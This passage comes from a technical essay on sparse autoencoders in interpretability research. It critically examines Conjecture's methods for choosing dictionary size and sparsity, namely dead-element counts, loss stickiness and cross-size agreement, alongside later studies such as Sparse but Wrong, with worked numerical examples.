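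This was encouraging, but a researcher who sees dead elements can't tell from one run whether the dictionary size or the L1 coefficient caused them. The team also tested only one number of true features, so it did not show that the threshold changes with that number. Sharkey and colleagues later repeated the count on toy data with more features per dimension, but still with 512 in total.

The team also capped its plot at 100 dead elements to make small counts easier to see. If the penalty deactivated exactly the surplus elements, a dictionary of 4,096 elements would have 3,584 dead ones, and counting the other 512 would give the number of features in a single run. Because of the cap, readers can't tell from the plot whether this happened.

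### How the count led to a figure of 100,000 features

The team then tried the test on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters that it had trained on Wikipedia. The model's main activation vector had 256 numbers for each word or word fragment. The autoencoders used activations from inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately. The team saw no dead elements in the second layer, which it considered roughly representative, even with the largest dictionaries.

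By this test, those dictionaries were still too small. That would mean the model has more than 100,000 features, or about 390 for each of its 256 dimensions, compared with two per dimension in the toy data. If the MLP was four times as wide as the residual stream, as is standard in the GPT-2 design the team used, the autoencoders' inputs had 1,024 dimensions, which gives about 98 features per input dimension.

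The team noted that that many features were geometrically possible, and that the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries was already of a similar order of magnitude. But it told readers to take the plot with "a very heavy pinch of salt", and suggested that noise in the data might be keeping the elements active. It warned that if the estimate was about right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them.

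Sharkey later regretted publishing the number. He felt many people had read too much into it despite the caveats, and that the team could have prevented this by leaving out the figure or the language model results.

Layer 0, the first layer, was an exception, with dead elements appearing at a dictionary size of around 10,240. The team did not know why, but suspected that it had undertrained the larger dictionaries, which might have developed dead elements with more training. In reply to a commenter, the team roughly estimated that layer 0 had about as many features as the vocabulary has entries, which is five times the size at which elements died. If 10,240 elements were already too many, any larger dictionary would be too large as well, so a lack of dead elements in it could not show that it was too small.

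### Surplus elements can stay active

An L1 penalty does not favor one element over two exact copies of it. A feature of strength 1 can be represented by one element with a coefficient of 1 or by two copies with coefficients of 0.5 each, and the reconstruction and the penalty are the same either way. Conjecture thought the penalty would probably kill all but the most accurate of several duplicate elements, but this reasoning does not apply when the copies are exact.

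If the two copies instead point 10 degrees to opposite sides of the true direction, their coefficients must add up to about 1.015. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, replacing them with one accurate element lowers the loss by only about 0.0015, so the pressure to remove a duplicate is weak.

Extra elements can lower the loss, for example by representing combinations of features that often occur together. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes another case, in which a feature occupies a circle instead of a single direction. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 elements divided the circle into arcs, and more elements slightly reduced the loss. A dictionary may use extra elements in these ways instead of representing rarer features, so it could keep growing without dead elements while some features still had no element.

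Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained L1 autoencoders on 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 elements raised the average number active on an input from about 78 to 120, although only about six true features were present. In 5 of 20 runs with the larger dictionary, at least one feature had two elements closely aligned with it. Some of the extra elements were clearly activating, even though the dictionary had matched fewer than 4 per cent of the true features. However, the penalty was weak, equivalent to an L1 coefficient of 0.002 in the summed loss, while the coefficients that worked on Conjecture's toy data convert to 0.015 to 0.15. A stronger penalty might have kept more of the extra elements from activating.

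Noise can also keep elements active. A commenter on Conjecture's report warned that an autoencoder can use many sparse elements to fit noise unless it has far more data than parameters. Conjecture's team had about 15 million activation vectors, or 150 per element for a dictionary of 100,000, and strongly suspected that a shortage of data had caused some of its problems. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used 8 billion vectors for dictionaries of up to 131,072 elements, or about 61,000 per element for the largest.

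Conjecture's averaged penalty probably also made the test less sensitive, because at any fixed L1 coefficient it penalized surplus elements least in the largest dictionaries, where a strong penalty mattered most for the test. This is an inference from the formula, since the team did not check it on the language model.

Some elements are useless even though they occasionally activate. In one of their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a large group of elements that each activated on roughly one in ten million tokens (words or word fragments). They could interpret almost none of such elements and thought the training process had created them. With longer training, more of them stopped activating altogether.

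Whether such an element counts as dead depends on how much data the researcher checks. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) call an element dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. An element that activates on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of meeting that definition in any given stretch of that length. Bricken and colleagues checked about 102 million activation vectors. The same element would activate about ten times on average in that sample, so it would almost never count as dead.

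The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a more extreme case when he replicated their work on another small model. None of his elements were dead, but more than half activated on fewer than one input in 10,000. Almost all of these rare elements had nearly the same encoder weights, and he could not work out what they detected. Conjecture's test would not have detected any problem with this dictionary.

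### Elements can die while features remain unlearned

The test also assumes that no element dies while there are still features to learn. *SynthSAEBench* trained dictionaries of only 4,096 elements on its standard dataset, which has 16,384 known features, yet some elements still died in Matryoshka autoencoders when they could use only a few elements per input. This type of autoencoder has no L1 penalty, so the result contradicts the general assumption but does not test it in Conjecture's set-up.

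The L1 penalty can itself make useful elements stop activating. Suppose a feature has strength 0.5 and an untrained element has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it. Their inner product is 0.1, and an L1 coefficient of 0.2 lowers the best activation by 0.1, to zero. The element stops activating before training can turn it towards the feature. In an Anthropic research update of February 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues described the loss of elements to the penalty before they reach a useful direction as "a constant struggle".

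Bricken and colleagues list other things that affect the number of dead elements, including a high learning rate (large adjustments at each training step), small batches, repetitive data and the choice of optimiser. A researcher can change any of these without changing the number of features in the network.

Death rates also differ greatly between networks. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used identical settings on several networks and found almost no dead elements for GPT-2 but 72 per cent for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They traced most of the difference to the average activation vector, μ. Before the ReLU, an element with encoder weights w has the value

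w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, the second term can never bring the total above zero, and the element is dead before training starts. Simon and colleagues measure the risk by γ, the length of μ divided by the overall spread of the activations around it. For randomly initialised elements that they check on 100,000 inputs, the predicted share that the ReLU leaves dead is

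Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The formula gives about 0.001 per cent for γ = 1, 20 per cent for γ = 5 and 39 per cent for γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. The limit is 50 per cent, since about half of all random directions point away from μ. Their autoencoders also kept only the largest few activations on each input, which can kill many more elements. Across 454 combinations of network and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with deaths from the ReLU alone and 0.89 with deaths from this competition.

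The formula does not include the number of true features. Conjecture's toy data could not have shown the problem either, because its random feature directions largely cancel out on average. The data's γ is only about 0.1, so the formula predicts essentially no dead elements at the start.

Subtracting the average activation before training removes the constant term. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of elements that were dead at the start from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. It also helped autoencoders find more features. On the protein model ESM3, Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching element:

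| Dictionary size | Without subtracting the average | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Without the correction, about 75 per cent of the elements for this layer were dead by the end of training. By Conjecture's test, this would suggest that the dictionary was too large. But with the correction, the number of concepts was still rising at 8,192 elements, so the original dictionaries lacked concepts that better training could have recovered at the same size.

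### Reviving dead elements

Later researchers mostly treated dead elements as a training fault and tried to repair them. Bricken and colleagues used resampling. At four points in training, they identified the elements that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs and picked one input for each dead element, with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss, to favor badly reconstructed inputs.

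Resampling set each dead element's dictionary direction to the direction of its chosen input. It gave the element's encoder weights the same direction but only a fifth of the average length for live elements, so that the element would at first activate weakly and on similar inputs. Resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of elements that were likely to be interpretable, so many of the dead elements could be made useful. This doesn't prove that they came to represent missing true features, because a revived element can also lower the loss by splitting a feature already in the dictionary.

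Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of elements died without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started each element's encoder weights in the same direction as its dictionary element and added an auxiliary loss. This loss uses some of the dead elements to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave, which gives training a signal about how to adjust the dead elements. With both changes, only 7 per cent of the elements were dead in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. They contrast this with the largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which had 34 million elements but only 12 million live ones. The two dictionaries are for different language models, so we can't tell from the live counts which model has more features.

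Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss mainly prevents more elements from dying during training and does little for those that a large average activation has already silenced. On their worst networks, more than 75 per cent of elements stayed dead even with this loss.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) shows that the number of dead elements depends strongly on the auxiliary loss and the encoder. In its main experiments, which used the auxiliary loss, at least 99 per cent of elements were alive in dictionaries of 65,536. Without that loss, standard autoencoders a quarter of that size left 61 to 83 per cent of their elements dead in three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. On the model Gemma-2-2B, the standard encoder without the auxiliary loss left 54 to 69 per cent dead, while an encoder that scored inputs by cosine similarity instead of the inner product left at most 0.1 per cent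 dead. Changing the encoder does not change how many features Gemma has, so the number of dead elements is not a reliable measure of the number of true features.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and Yao, 2025) explains dead elements through the mathematics of the training problem, including spurious optima, where training can get stuck although better solutions exist. A dictionary stuck at such an optimum may have dead elements whether or not it is too large.

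The number of dead elements is therefore weak evidence about the number of features. A high count may come from a training fault, and a count near zero may come from elements that duplicate each other or fit noise, or from a successful repair of dead elements. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead elements on every language model they tried, so Conjecture's similar result on its own small model does little to support the figure of 100,000.

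The number of dead elements is still useful for measuring how much of a dictionary is in use. As Simon and colleagues point out, a dictionary of 32,000 elements with 70 per cent dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts. Researchers comparing dictionary sizes should therefore compare the numbers of live elements, since a larger dictionary may have fewer of them.

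## Can the loss or the activation count reveal the right sparsity strength?

Conjecture's second method uses how the loss changes as the L1 coefficient rises, since the lowest loss does not identify the best dictionary. The team noticed a pattern in these changes, which it called loss stickiness, and hoped it would identify the good coefficients.

### Flat stretches on the toy data

The team trained autoencoders with 512 elements, the correct number for its toy data, and plotted the two parts of the loss, reconstruction error and L1 loss, on a log scale. As the L1 coefficient rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant and then jumped. The L1 loss also had a flat stretch, then fell to zero once the penalty was so strong that no element activated. The dictionary's MMCS with the true features was high where the two flat stretches overlapped, so the overlap might show which coefficients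 to use.

The earlier one-feature example shows how much of this pattern to expect. There the best activation was c = s − α/2, where s is the strength of the feature and α is the L1 coefficient. The remaining error, (s − c)², is therefore α²/4 until α reaches 2s. Beyond that point the element is silent and the error stays at s². For s = 2:

| L1 coefficient α | Activation c | Reconstruction error |
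|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.0025 |
| 0.3 | 1.85 | 0.0225 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 4 |

The activations behave much like the L1 loss that the team described. They barely change while the coefficient is small, then drop to zero. (This assumes that the plotted loss is the size of the activations alone. Multiplied by α, it would rise almost in proportion to α and have only a short flat top near α = s.)

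In the one-feature case, the reconstruction error grows a hundredfold whenever α grows tenfold, so on a log scale it rises steadily, with no plateau or jump. The observed plateau must come from something that the one-feature case leaves out.

Interference between features is a likely reason the loss looks almost flat. In the toy data, a readout along an active feature's direction also picks up about 0.07 from the other four active features. If the encoder doesn't correct this, the squared errors of the five readouts add up to about 0.026, whatever the penalty. The coefficients that worked on these data convert to 0.015 to 0.15 for a summed penalty. Over that range, shrinkage of the five activations adds between 0.0003 and 0.028, so the total error would only double, from about 0.026 to 0.054. That change looks small on a log scale that extends to about 1.7, the error when nothing activates.

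This estimate is rough, and a trained encoder may correct some of the interference. But if the estimate is about right, the plateau shows only that the penalty adds little to an error that was already there, and it gives no information about the directions in the dictionary.

A wrong dictionary can also produce a curve of the same shape. In the earlier example with every element tilted by 45 degrees, an input that contains one feature at strength 1 needs two perpendicular elements at 0.71 each. Each activation shrinks by α/2, so the error is α²/2 until both activations reach zero at α ≈ 1.41. This is twice the error with the correct dictionary, but both errors grow in proportion to α², so a researcher could not tell from this curve alone that the directions were wrong.

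### Two losses on one map

The team also searched for the dictionary size by varying it along with the sparsity strength and combining the two losses into one number. They took the logarithm of each loss, subtracted the mean over all runs and divided by the standard deviation to put the two on similar scales, then added the results. They left out runs whose L1 loss was zero, because zero has no logarithm.

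Like the MMCS map, the resulting map showed a diagonal edge where the penalty became too strong. It also showed curved lines of equal combined loss, and the team suggested that the peaks of these curves marked the best L1 coefficient for each dictionary size. A dictionary that was too small would have no peak, because any increase in sparsity would worsen its reconstruction.

The team conceded that the right dictionary size was harder to read from this map. One reason is that a good reconstruction with large activations can have the same combined loss as a worse one with smaller activations. The standard deviations also depend on which settings the researcher tried, so adding a few runs with very strong penalties would change how much each loss counts in the sum. And the averaged L1 loss fell automatically as the dictionary grew. Steiner called the map "cursed" and asked whether one of the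 losses would be enough on its own. The team agreed that it was probably better to look at each loss separately.

### No elbow in the language model

On the second layer of the small language model, the diagonal edge was still there. The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 elements, and there was a flat region at around 32,000 elements over a wide range of L1 coefficients, but the map had no clear peak. The count of dead elements had suggested a size of more than 100,000. The Conjecture team thought its dictionaries might still be too small and did not commit to an estimate.

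The team had measured these losses on its training data, so some of the improvement in the larger dictionaries may have been overfitting.

Anthropic's researchers had the same difficulty in their own pilot work. One of them commented that they had found clear elbows, or sharp bends, in the loss on synthetic data but none so far on real data, and he considered this an important unsolved problem. He gave no details, but a second group using its own code had seen the same contrast, so the map and the averaged penalty are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

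Unequal feature strengths could partly explain why the loss rises smoothly. Features with strengths from 0.01 to 10 would stop activating at coefficients from 0.02 to 20. The loss adds up all these separate transitions, so this could happen even with a perfect dictionary. In the toy data, every feature had the same range of strengths, which kept the transitions closer together.

The team dropped loss stickiness from its next round of work in early 2023, though it had no theoretical objection to the method. It disliked the combined measure, and showing the two losses separately would have required more plots for little gain. The loss had also distinguished full recovery from partial recovery less clearly than the other methods did. The team expected to use the losses again in some other form.

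### Choosing a point on a trade-off curve

Researchers who found no elbow often trained autoencoders with different sparsity strengths and plotted reconstruction error against L0, the average number of elements active on one input. Cunningham and colleagues presented their results this way. These curves help compare two kinds of autoencoder, because one with lower error at every L0 appears to be better. They are less useful for choosing an L0, because any gain in sparsity along a curve also increases the error.

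*AudioSAE* (2026), a recent example on models that process sound, compares expansion factors of 8 and 32 and five values of L0 from 25 to 200. It selects an expansion factor of 8 and an L0 of 50 as the best compromise between reconstruction, sparsity and the number of inactive elements. These practical criteria are sensible, but none of them measures whether the elements match true features. Someone who cared more about accuracy could reasonably have chosen an L0 of 100.

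### Estimating how many features are active

If the data contain a certain number of active features per input, one could try to measure that number and use it as a target. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) looked for a measure that would be about k when k features were fully active, stay the same if all activations were multiplied by a constant, and change smoothly when the activations changed slightly.

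On synthetic data, counting the non-zero coefficients gave too high a number. Deng and his co-authors got better results by dividing the average sum of the coefficients by the average largest coefficient. If an input has five coefficients of 1 and twenty of 0.01, the count is 25, while this ratio is 5.2.

They preferred a similar measure, the normalised loss, which divides the total loss by α times the average largest coefficient. It equals the earlier ratio when the reconstruction is perfect, and otherwise adds a term for the reconstruction error. In the one-feature case with s = 2 and α = 1, the loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, and dividing by 1.5 gives 1.17. This is fairly close to the true number of features, 1, even though the penalty has removed a quarter of the activation.

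On synthetic data, both measures tracked the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also separated three sparse datasets from three non-sparse ones. Deng and colleagues applied the normalised loss to several families of small language models and found much lower values than for random Gaussian data. In four small versions of BERT, the first and last layers were the sparsest, which suggests that the best sparsity strength may differ between layers of the same network.

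The measures have two weaknesses as a guide to L0. They undercount features of unequal strength. For example, if five features have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coefficients add up to 2.5 on average and the largest averages 0.83, so the ratio is 3 rather than 5. The measures may also fail when there are far more features than dimensions, as in a network with 100,000 features in a few hundred dimensions, because sparse data then begin to look Gaussian.

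### Setting the number directly

Shi and colleagues point out that the L1 penalty rewards smaller activations even when the same elements stay active. TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues used, avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. With k = 50 and 1,000 inputs, it keeps the 50,000 largest activations, so a complicated input might use 80 elements and a simple one 20. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each element, and a penalty controls L0 indirectly.

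Setting L0 explicitly makes comparisons fairer. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) trained eight kinds of sparse autoencoder on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in a board game. At each kind's default settings, L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, although the activations had only 512 dimensions. Any difference between two kinds could have come from sparsity alone, so the study also compared them at matched L0.

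The researcher still has to choose k, and the best choice can depend on the purpose. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) varied k from 8 to 128 in dictionaries of 1,024 elements for an image model. In most cases, the elements matched human-labelled concepts best at k = 16 or 32, and larger values generally did worse. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to estimate causal effects from text. Fewer active elements generally reduced the error of the estimate, but more active elements improved how often its confidence interval contained the true effect. The paper recommends choosing k according to which of these two matters more, and calls for further guidance.

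*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK autoencoders and chooses the penalty's strength without labels. Among the strengths at which the autoencoder reconstructs the data at least as well as it does without the penalty, it picks the one with the highest monosemanticity score, which measures whether each element responds to one kind of input. But k must still be chosen separately.

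Other designs let the number of active elements vary with the input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates how complex a text is and uses the estimate to set the number between a minimum and a maximum. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number during training. Both use more active elements for more complex inputs, which is plausible. However, an autoencoder could correctly rank inputs by how many features are active and still use twice that many elements on each input.

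### What the wrong number does to a dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and is not a matter of preference as a trade-off curve implies. They argue that missing this value gives the wrong features. They built toy data from 50 features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions. The features' activations were correlated, and 11 features were active on average. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on this data with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18.

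At an L0 of 11, the dictionary matched the true features exactly. At 18, many elements were still correct, but others had become mixtures. At 5, every element was a mixture of correlated features. Setting L0 too low therefore did more harm than setting it too high, which is evidence against treating sparsity as good in itself.

Better training would not have fixed the dictionary trained at an L0 of 5, because the correct dictionary has a higher error at that L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed the correct dictionary only 5 active elements per input, its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed dictionary that training had found. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the mixed dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one. A researcher who compared dictionaries by reconstruction at the same low L0 would therefore have rejected the true features.

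The paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two perpendicular features both have strength 1 when active, and only one element may activate. The first feature appears alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both features appear on another 40 per cent, and neither appears on the rest. An element aligned exactly with the first feature has no error when that feature is alone and an error of 1 when both are present, so its average error over all inputs is 0.4. An element that mixes the two features in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4 has an error of 0.31 when the first is alone and 0.08 when both are present, so its average is 0.15, well below that of the exact element.

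This example is extreme, since the second feature never appears alone. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error whenever some inputs have more active features than the limit allows. Suppose two features of strength 1 are active on an input, but the limit leaves room for only one of their elements. Tilting that element of the correct dictionary towards the other feature by a small amount ε lowers the squared error by about 2ε. On an input where the other feature is absent, the same tilt raises the error by only about ε². With ε = 0.1, the error falls by about 0.2 on the first kind of input and rises by about 0.01 on the second, so the tilt lowers the total error even if the second kind is nearly twenty times as common.

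The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, yet a smaller toy experiment showed no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. This difference may arise because the proof assumes an autoencoder without biases. A trained autoencoder adds a constant to every reconstruction, which could absorb the average contribution of an unrelated feature. When the features were positively correlated, the dictionary elements took on a positive share of each other's features, and when they were negatively correlated, the share was negative.

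### A check that needs only the dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for a trace of a wrong L0 in the dictionary itself. If many elements have each absorbed some of the same common feature, they should overlap with one another more than they would otherwise. Their measure is the average overlap between all pairs of elements:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If two elements track different perpendicular features, their cosine similarity is 0. If each also contains a share of 0.3 of a third feature, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. One trains autoencoders at many values of L0 and looks for the value with the lowest c_dec. An earlier version of the paper used a measure based on how strongly the elements lined up with arbitrary inputs, and the researcher had to pick a rank at which to read it. With c_dec, there is no rank to pick, and it can be computed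 from the trained dictionaries alone.

A low c_dec does not prove that a dictionary is right. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, so their c_dec is 0, even though each is an even blend of the two features in the earlier example. The measure works only if training at the wrong L0 tends to produce overlapping elements, which has to be tested experimentally.

On the toy data, the minimum was indeed at the true L0 of 11, and it stayed roughly there when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions so that they interfered. They also tried JumpReLU autoencoders on this data and found that L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. This is also a kind of stickiness, but in the number of active elements, which is much easier to interpret than the loss.

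### How the check did on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained dictionaries of 32,768 elements on two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows the true L0 of these models, so they compared c_dec with sparse probing, which measures how well a few dictionary elements can identify a labelled property of a text, such as its language. They ran more than 100 of these probing tasks.

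For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it fell steeply as L0 rose and then stayed nearly flat, with its minimum somewhere in the flat region. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, just above the range where c_dec rises steeply as L0 falls. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum of c_dec was also at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK autoencoders, but around 250 to 300 for JumpReLU ones.

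The agreement with probing is encouraging, but it required changing the rule. The right L0 was at the minimum of c_dec on toy data but at the bend in the curve for layer 5 of Gemma. A researcher without probing results would have had to choose between the two, which can be far apart when the curve is nearly flat. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where those exist. They think the case for using it is strongest in models of biology or chemistry, which may have no labelled probing tasks.

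How strongly the agreement counts as evidence also depends on how reliable the probing test is. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six common ways of scoring sparse autoencoders and found that a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable. Repeating it on one autoencoder with different random seeds changed the accuracy so little that, with five elements per probe, a difference as small as 0.008 was meaningful. The test could also distinguish autoencoders that differed greatly, including ones with L0 set to 50 and 100.

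The probing test was much weaker at separating close variants. Chanin trained four similar autoencoders three times each, and when the probe could use 16 elements, a different autoencoder scored best in each of the three rounds. *Sparse but Wrong* had relied on 16-element probes, among others. The test can therefore support the claim that an L0 of 200 is better than 20 for Gemma, but probably not that it is better than 250. Chanin is an author of both papers, so this is a check on the test, not an independent replication of c_dec.

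Most of the public dictionaries that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most are too sparse. That is a large extrapolation from a few layers of two small models. The best values of 16 to 32 in the image study do not contradict their conclusion, because that study used a different type of model and dictionaries of only 1,024 elements.

The search takes a lot of compute because each value of L0 needs its own training run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 during training instead. They started high and lowered it slowly, because a period of training with L0 too low can permanently damage the dictionary. This worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

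A BatchTopK dictionary may also have no single correct L0. In layer 12 of Gemma, most elements aligned less with arbitrary inputs at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But a separate group aligned with them very strongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some elements and too low for others, since BatchTopK applies the same threshold to all elements. JumpReLU can adjust the threshold for each element, which may be why it did better in probing at high L0.

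The correct L0 also changes with the dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their toy autoencoder only 25 elements for the 50 features, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. That is the average number active among the 25 most common features. Even at that L0, the elements contained parts of the features that had no element of their own. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average, but its recommended dictionary has room for only a quarter of the features, so by the same reasoning its best L0 should be below 34. In a language model, researchers don't know the total number of features or what share of them a dictionary can hold, so they can at best use c_dec to find a suitable L0 for a dictionary size they have already chosen.

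## Does agreement between dictionaries of different sizes reveal the number of features?

Conjecture's third method compares trained dictionaries with one another. The team reasoned that two runs that both find the true features must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order of its elements, while runs that miss them can go wrong in many different ways. In the earlier two-feature example, one run might tilt every element by 45 degrees and another by 30.

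Arora and colleagues had already relied on agreement between repeated runs, but for dictionaries of a single size. Conjecture trained dictionaries of many sizes and compared each one with all the larger ones, using the MMCS formula with the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. When there were several larger dictionaries, the team averaged the scores. The largest dictionary has nothing to be compared with, so a researcher must train at least one dictionary larger than the sizes under consideration.

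### The four cases and the predicted peak

The team predicted how well two dictionaries would agree in four cases. Suppose there are 512 true features and the L1 coefficient is suitable. If both dictionaries have 512 elements, both learn the true features, and agreement is as high as possible.

The team expected lower agreement if one of the dictionaries had only 256 elements, because that dictionary would contain blends of features or only the most common ones.

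If one dictionary has 512 elements and the other has 1,024, both contain the true features. The larger one also has surplus elements, most of them dead, but these don't affect the agreement score, because only the best match for each element of the smaller dictionary counts. Agreement should be about as high as between two dictionaries of the right size.

If both dictionaries are too large, with 1,024 and 2,048 elements, the surplus does reduce the score. A dead element keeps roughly the direction it had when it died, which is unlikely to be that of a true feature. The smaller dictionary's dead elements therefore have only poor matches in the larger one, and these lower the average.

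Based on these cases, agreement should rise until the smaller dictionary has 512 elements, then fall as dead elements make up more of it. The wrong L1 coefficient should also lower agreement, since the dictionaries would then miss the true features. The team reported this pattern in its toy data, with the highest agreement at the right size and the best L1 coefficient, and concluded that one could perhaps use the score to search for good settings.

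### A peak at half the true size

Robert Huben, a co-author of the study by Cunningham and colleagues, read the team's plot differently. To him, agreement looked very high over a wide range of settings, including some dictionaries with fewer elements than true features. It seemed to be highest at 256 elements, half the number of true features, with an L1 coefficient of about 0.18. Huben was judging from the colours of a published plot, so the exact position is uncertain. But if he was right, a researcher who chose the dictionary size with the highest agreement would have had room for only half the features.

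Huben suggested that a small dictionary learns the most common true features exactly, in order of frequency, rather than learning blends. The team had mentioned this possibility in its own account of small dictionaries, but this kind of learning would not lead to low agreement. The score is an average over only the smaller dictionary's elements. If those elements are true features, a larger dictionary that contains every feature has a perfect match for each of them, and the features missing from the smaller dictionary don't enter the average.

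Common features are likely to emerge first because leaving out a feature adds to the reconstruction error in proportion to how often the feature is active. In the later project that made each feature 1 per cent less likely than the one before, the most common feature is active about 170 times as often as the rarest, if we ignore the random part of the probabilities. The more common half of the features account for about 93 per cent of all activations. A commenter on Conjecture's follow-up post, *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, also expected the most frequent features to emerge first.

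The autoencoder has fewer examples of rare features to learn from, which could also explain why agreement might be higher at half the true size than at the full size. If the common half of a 512-element dictionary matches perfectly and the rare half matches at 0.9, the average is 0.95, while a 256-element dictionary of only the common half scores 1.

### How much agreement comes from chance

How far agreement should fall when a dictionary is too large depends on how well unrelated elements match. For two random directions in d dimensions, we can choose the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them. The cosine similarity is then the second direction's coordinate along that axis. The squares of the second direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. The mean cosine similarity is 0 by symmetry, so the standard deviation is 1/√d, or 0.0625 in 256 dimensions.

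The score uses the best of N matches, which is much higher than a typical one. In many dimensions, the cosine similarity roughly follows a normal distribution, and the probability of exceeding t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among N random directions, about one should exceed the level at which N·e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln N). Multiplying by the standard deviation gives the chance level:

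best match by chance ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

For N = 2,048 and d = 256, the formula gives √(2 × 7.62 / 256), or about 0.24. This is slightly too high, as the actual average best match is about 0.21. The formula also overestimates the average for 512 directions, giving 0.22 when the actual value is about 0.19.

The formula also comes close to a value measured in *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The formula predicts an average similarity of 0.16 between a feature and its closest neighbour, ignoring sign. The measured average is about 0.15, although the features were first pushed slightly apart.

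A similarity threshold set for a single pair of directions would be too low here. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems, uses a threshold of three standard deviations for a meaningful similarity, or about 0.108 in 768 dimensions. The best of 16,384 random matches would usually exceed that threshold.

The table shows what the test should find with 512 true features in 256 dimensions, if every surplus element points in a random direction.

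| Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Agreement if small dictionaries learn even blends | Agreement if small dictionaries learn the most common features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2,048 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

An even blend of two features has a similarity of 0.71 with each. This produces the low value in the first row and the peak that Conjecture predicted. But a dictionary of 256 common features scores 1, which turns the peak into a plateau. In the dictionary of 1,024 elements, half the elements match perfectly and half match at the chance level of 0.24, so the average is 0.62.

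The test can therefore detect a dictionary that is too large, but it may miss one that is too small. If Huben is right, a researcher should look for the size at which agreement starts to fall, not the size at which it is highest.

Even the fall in agreement depends on what happens to the surplus elements. If a dictionary of 1,024 elements contains two copies of every true feature, each copy has a perfect match in the larger dictionary, and agreement stays at 1. Counting dead elements fails in the same situation, because the copies are all active. The team proposed several methods in the hope that if some property of real data made one fail, the others would still work. But these two methods both assume that surplus elements don't duplicate true features, so getting the same answer from both is weaker evidence than it appears.

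### When small dictionaries learn blends

Conjecture could have tested Huben's explanation on its toy data by matching each element of a small dictionary to its closest true feature. The average cosine similarity would be 1 if the elements were exact features and about 0.71 if they were even blends of two. The team reported only the average from matching each true feature to its closest element, which also falls when the dictionary is missing features.

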